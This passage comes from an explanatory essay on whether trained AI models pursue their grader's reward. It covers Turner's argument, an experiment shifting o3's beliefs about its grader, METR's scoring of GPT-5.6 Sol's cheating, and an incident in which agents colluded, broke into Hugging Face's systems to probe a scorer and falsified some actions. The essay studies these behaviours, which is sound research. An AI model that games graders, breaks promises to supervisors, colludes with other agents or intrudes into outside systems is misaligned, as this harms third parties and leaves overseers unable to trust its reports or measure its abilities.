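The increase appeared only after the models had the training, so the cues alone didn't cause it. A designer who tests such a model without a cue would underestimate how often it misbehaves when a prompt mentions, say, a sandbox.

### Does the score become the goal?

A language model may train on thousands of tasks that have little in common except that a grader scores each one. Working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them, so training can reinforce this strategy across tasks, whereas it reinforces a task-specific habit only on the task where that habit helps. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to discover the strategy and rely on it.

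Suppose a designer trains three agents on 1,000 tasks, each worth 1 point, and the grader mistakenly rewards a shortcut instead of the intended solution on 50 of them. An agent that always does the intended task scores 950, while one that works out what the grader rewards and does that scores 1,000. Training favours the second agent over the first, but only because of the grader's mistakes. A third agent, which has learned the 50 shortcuts as habits and does the intended task everywhere else, also scores 1,000.

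The third agent is closer to what Turner describes in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and need not become something the agent wants. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are about the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens those. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has no reason to press it, because training never strengthened an interest in doing so.

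Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing it without reward. Some argue that training will produce such agents because it selects for high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in a room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce animals that optimise for doing so.

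Some methods in this field provably find the policy with the highest return. One is value iteration, the repeated calculation used for Sam's weekends. But value iteration works through every state, whereas a real agent learns only from what it tries. Turner gives the example of a drug on the other side of the world. Value iteration would count the drug's high reward when calculating the value of earlier states, so the resulting policy would be to go and get it. A person who never tries the drug never learns to seek it.

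The writer gwern disagrees, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner agrees that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, explicitly maximises reward, but doubts that this is relevant to agents people actually train. A later note limits Turner's essay to methods that adjust the policy directly, without a model of the environment.

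Turner also acknowledges that broad training may strengthen thoughts about reward on many tasks at once, but each task's own habits only narrowly. He adds that this training selects equally hard for doing the tasks themselves. He says he hasn't analysed agents that start out as pretrained language models. Such a model's pretraining text may have included a lot about graders and rewards, so it can produce thoughts about them early in reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen those thoughts.

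The two views suggest different behaviour when the task and the scorer conflict:

| Situation | An agent that cares about the score | An agent with reinforced habits |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that the grader rewards something the user doesn't want | Switches to it | Carries on as before |
| It learns that a familiar shortcut no longer earns reward | Drops the shortcut | May keep using it |
| Nobody scores the work | Loses its reason to do the task | Carries on as before |
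| It can change its own score directly | Changes it if it can get away with it | Has no particular interest in doing so |

Reward hacking on its own doesn't settle the dispute, because either agent might use a shortcut that earned reward in training.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested the first of these predictions by training two copies of the same model on invented documents about what the grader rewards and what someone else prefers. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about the preferences are part of the cause. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise that it was being tested.

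In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. They gave this task to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both taken from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The documents described either a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, or the reverse. With about 300 trials in each case, the models broke the promise this often:

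| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly followed the grader rather than the company's leaders, regardless of which preferred honesty. If it had only been following fixed habits, it should have broken the promise at similar rates after reading either set of documents. Before reading them, the late version broke the promise nearly 87% of the time, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general.

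They found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents conflicted on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

Training that deliberately taught reward hacking had a larger effect. It raised the average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the one Khursheed and colleagues used.

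More varied training may not correct this kind of objective, because an agent that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets full reward on every new task. Varied training worked in the coin game because an agent that runs to the right loses reward when the coin moves.

These results count against the idea that the models were only repeating old habits, but they don't show that the late version of o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, an agent that values reward as an end in itself. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their definition also covers a model that satisfies the grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself, and one that treats the grader's preferences as good advice about how to do the task. The experiment doesn't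 distinguish between these three motives.

### When cheating changes the measurement

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. With its usual set-up, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested.

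The estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, and only the scoring rule changes. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which comes closest to measuring performance on the intended tasks. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly, so this method may underestimate its ability. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing score. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated removes all the data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

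The amount of cheating doesn't establish what the model was pursuing either. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It also finds some reassurance in how open the misbehaviour was, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because they might have learned to hide it. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

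### Reading motives from agents' records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a computer-security benchmark when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

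Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of about 30–40% of its targets. The agents had found another way to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check their method and reject the answers. They therefore spent much of their joint effort trying to understand and mislead the scorer.

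OpenAI wasn't using such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. Their behaviour therefore followed what they believed the payoff rule to be, rather than the actual rule or the intended task.

To study motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The labelling agents marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

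Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels in detail. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose record it was reading, so its account may be too charitable. About 7% of the records contained actions that the agents had falsified, although the cases the researchers found were small tests. The researchers did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

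Even complete and accurate records might not show what an agent is pursuing. An agent that writes about satisfying the scorer may value the score itself, or treat the score as evidence that it has done the task. It may also be repeating a way of reasoning that earned reward in training.

Some of the agents' behaviour is also hard to explain if each wanted only to maximise its own score. Several volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts but help other agents learn about the scorer. However, many of these volunteers thought their attempts had already failed. One still had a large budget for its task, but decided its chances might be close to zero and the sacrifice was rational.

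A stronger test would be to change what the agents believe about the scorer and see whether they behave differently, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run new tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
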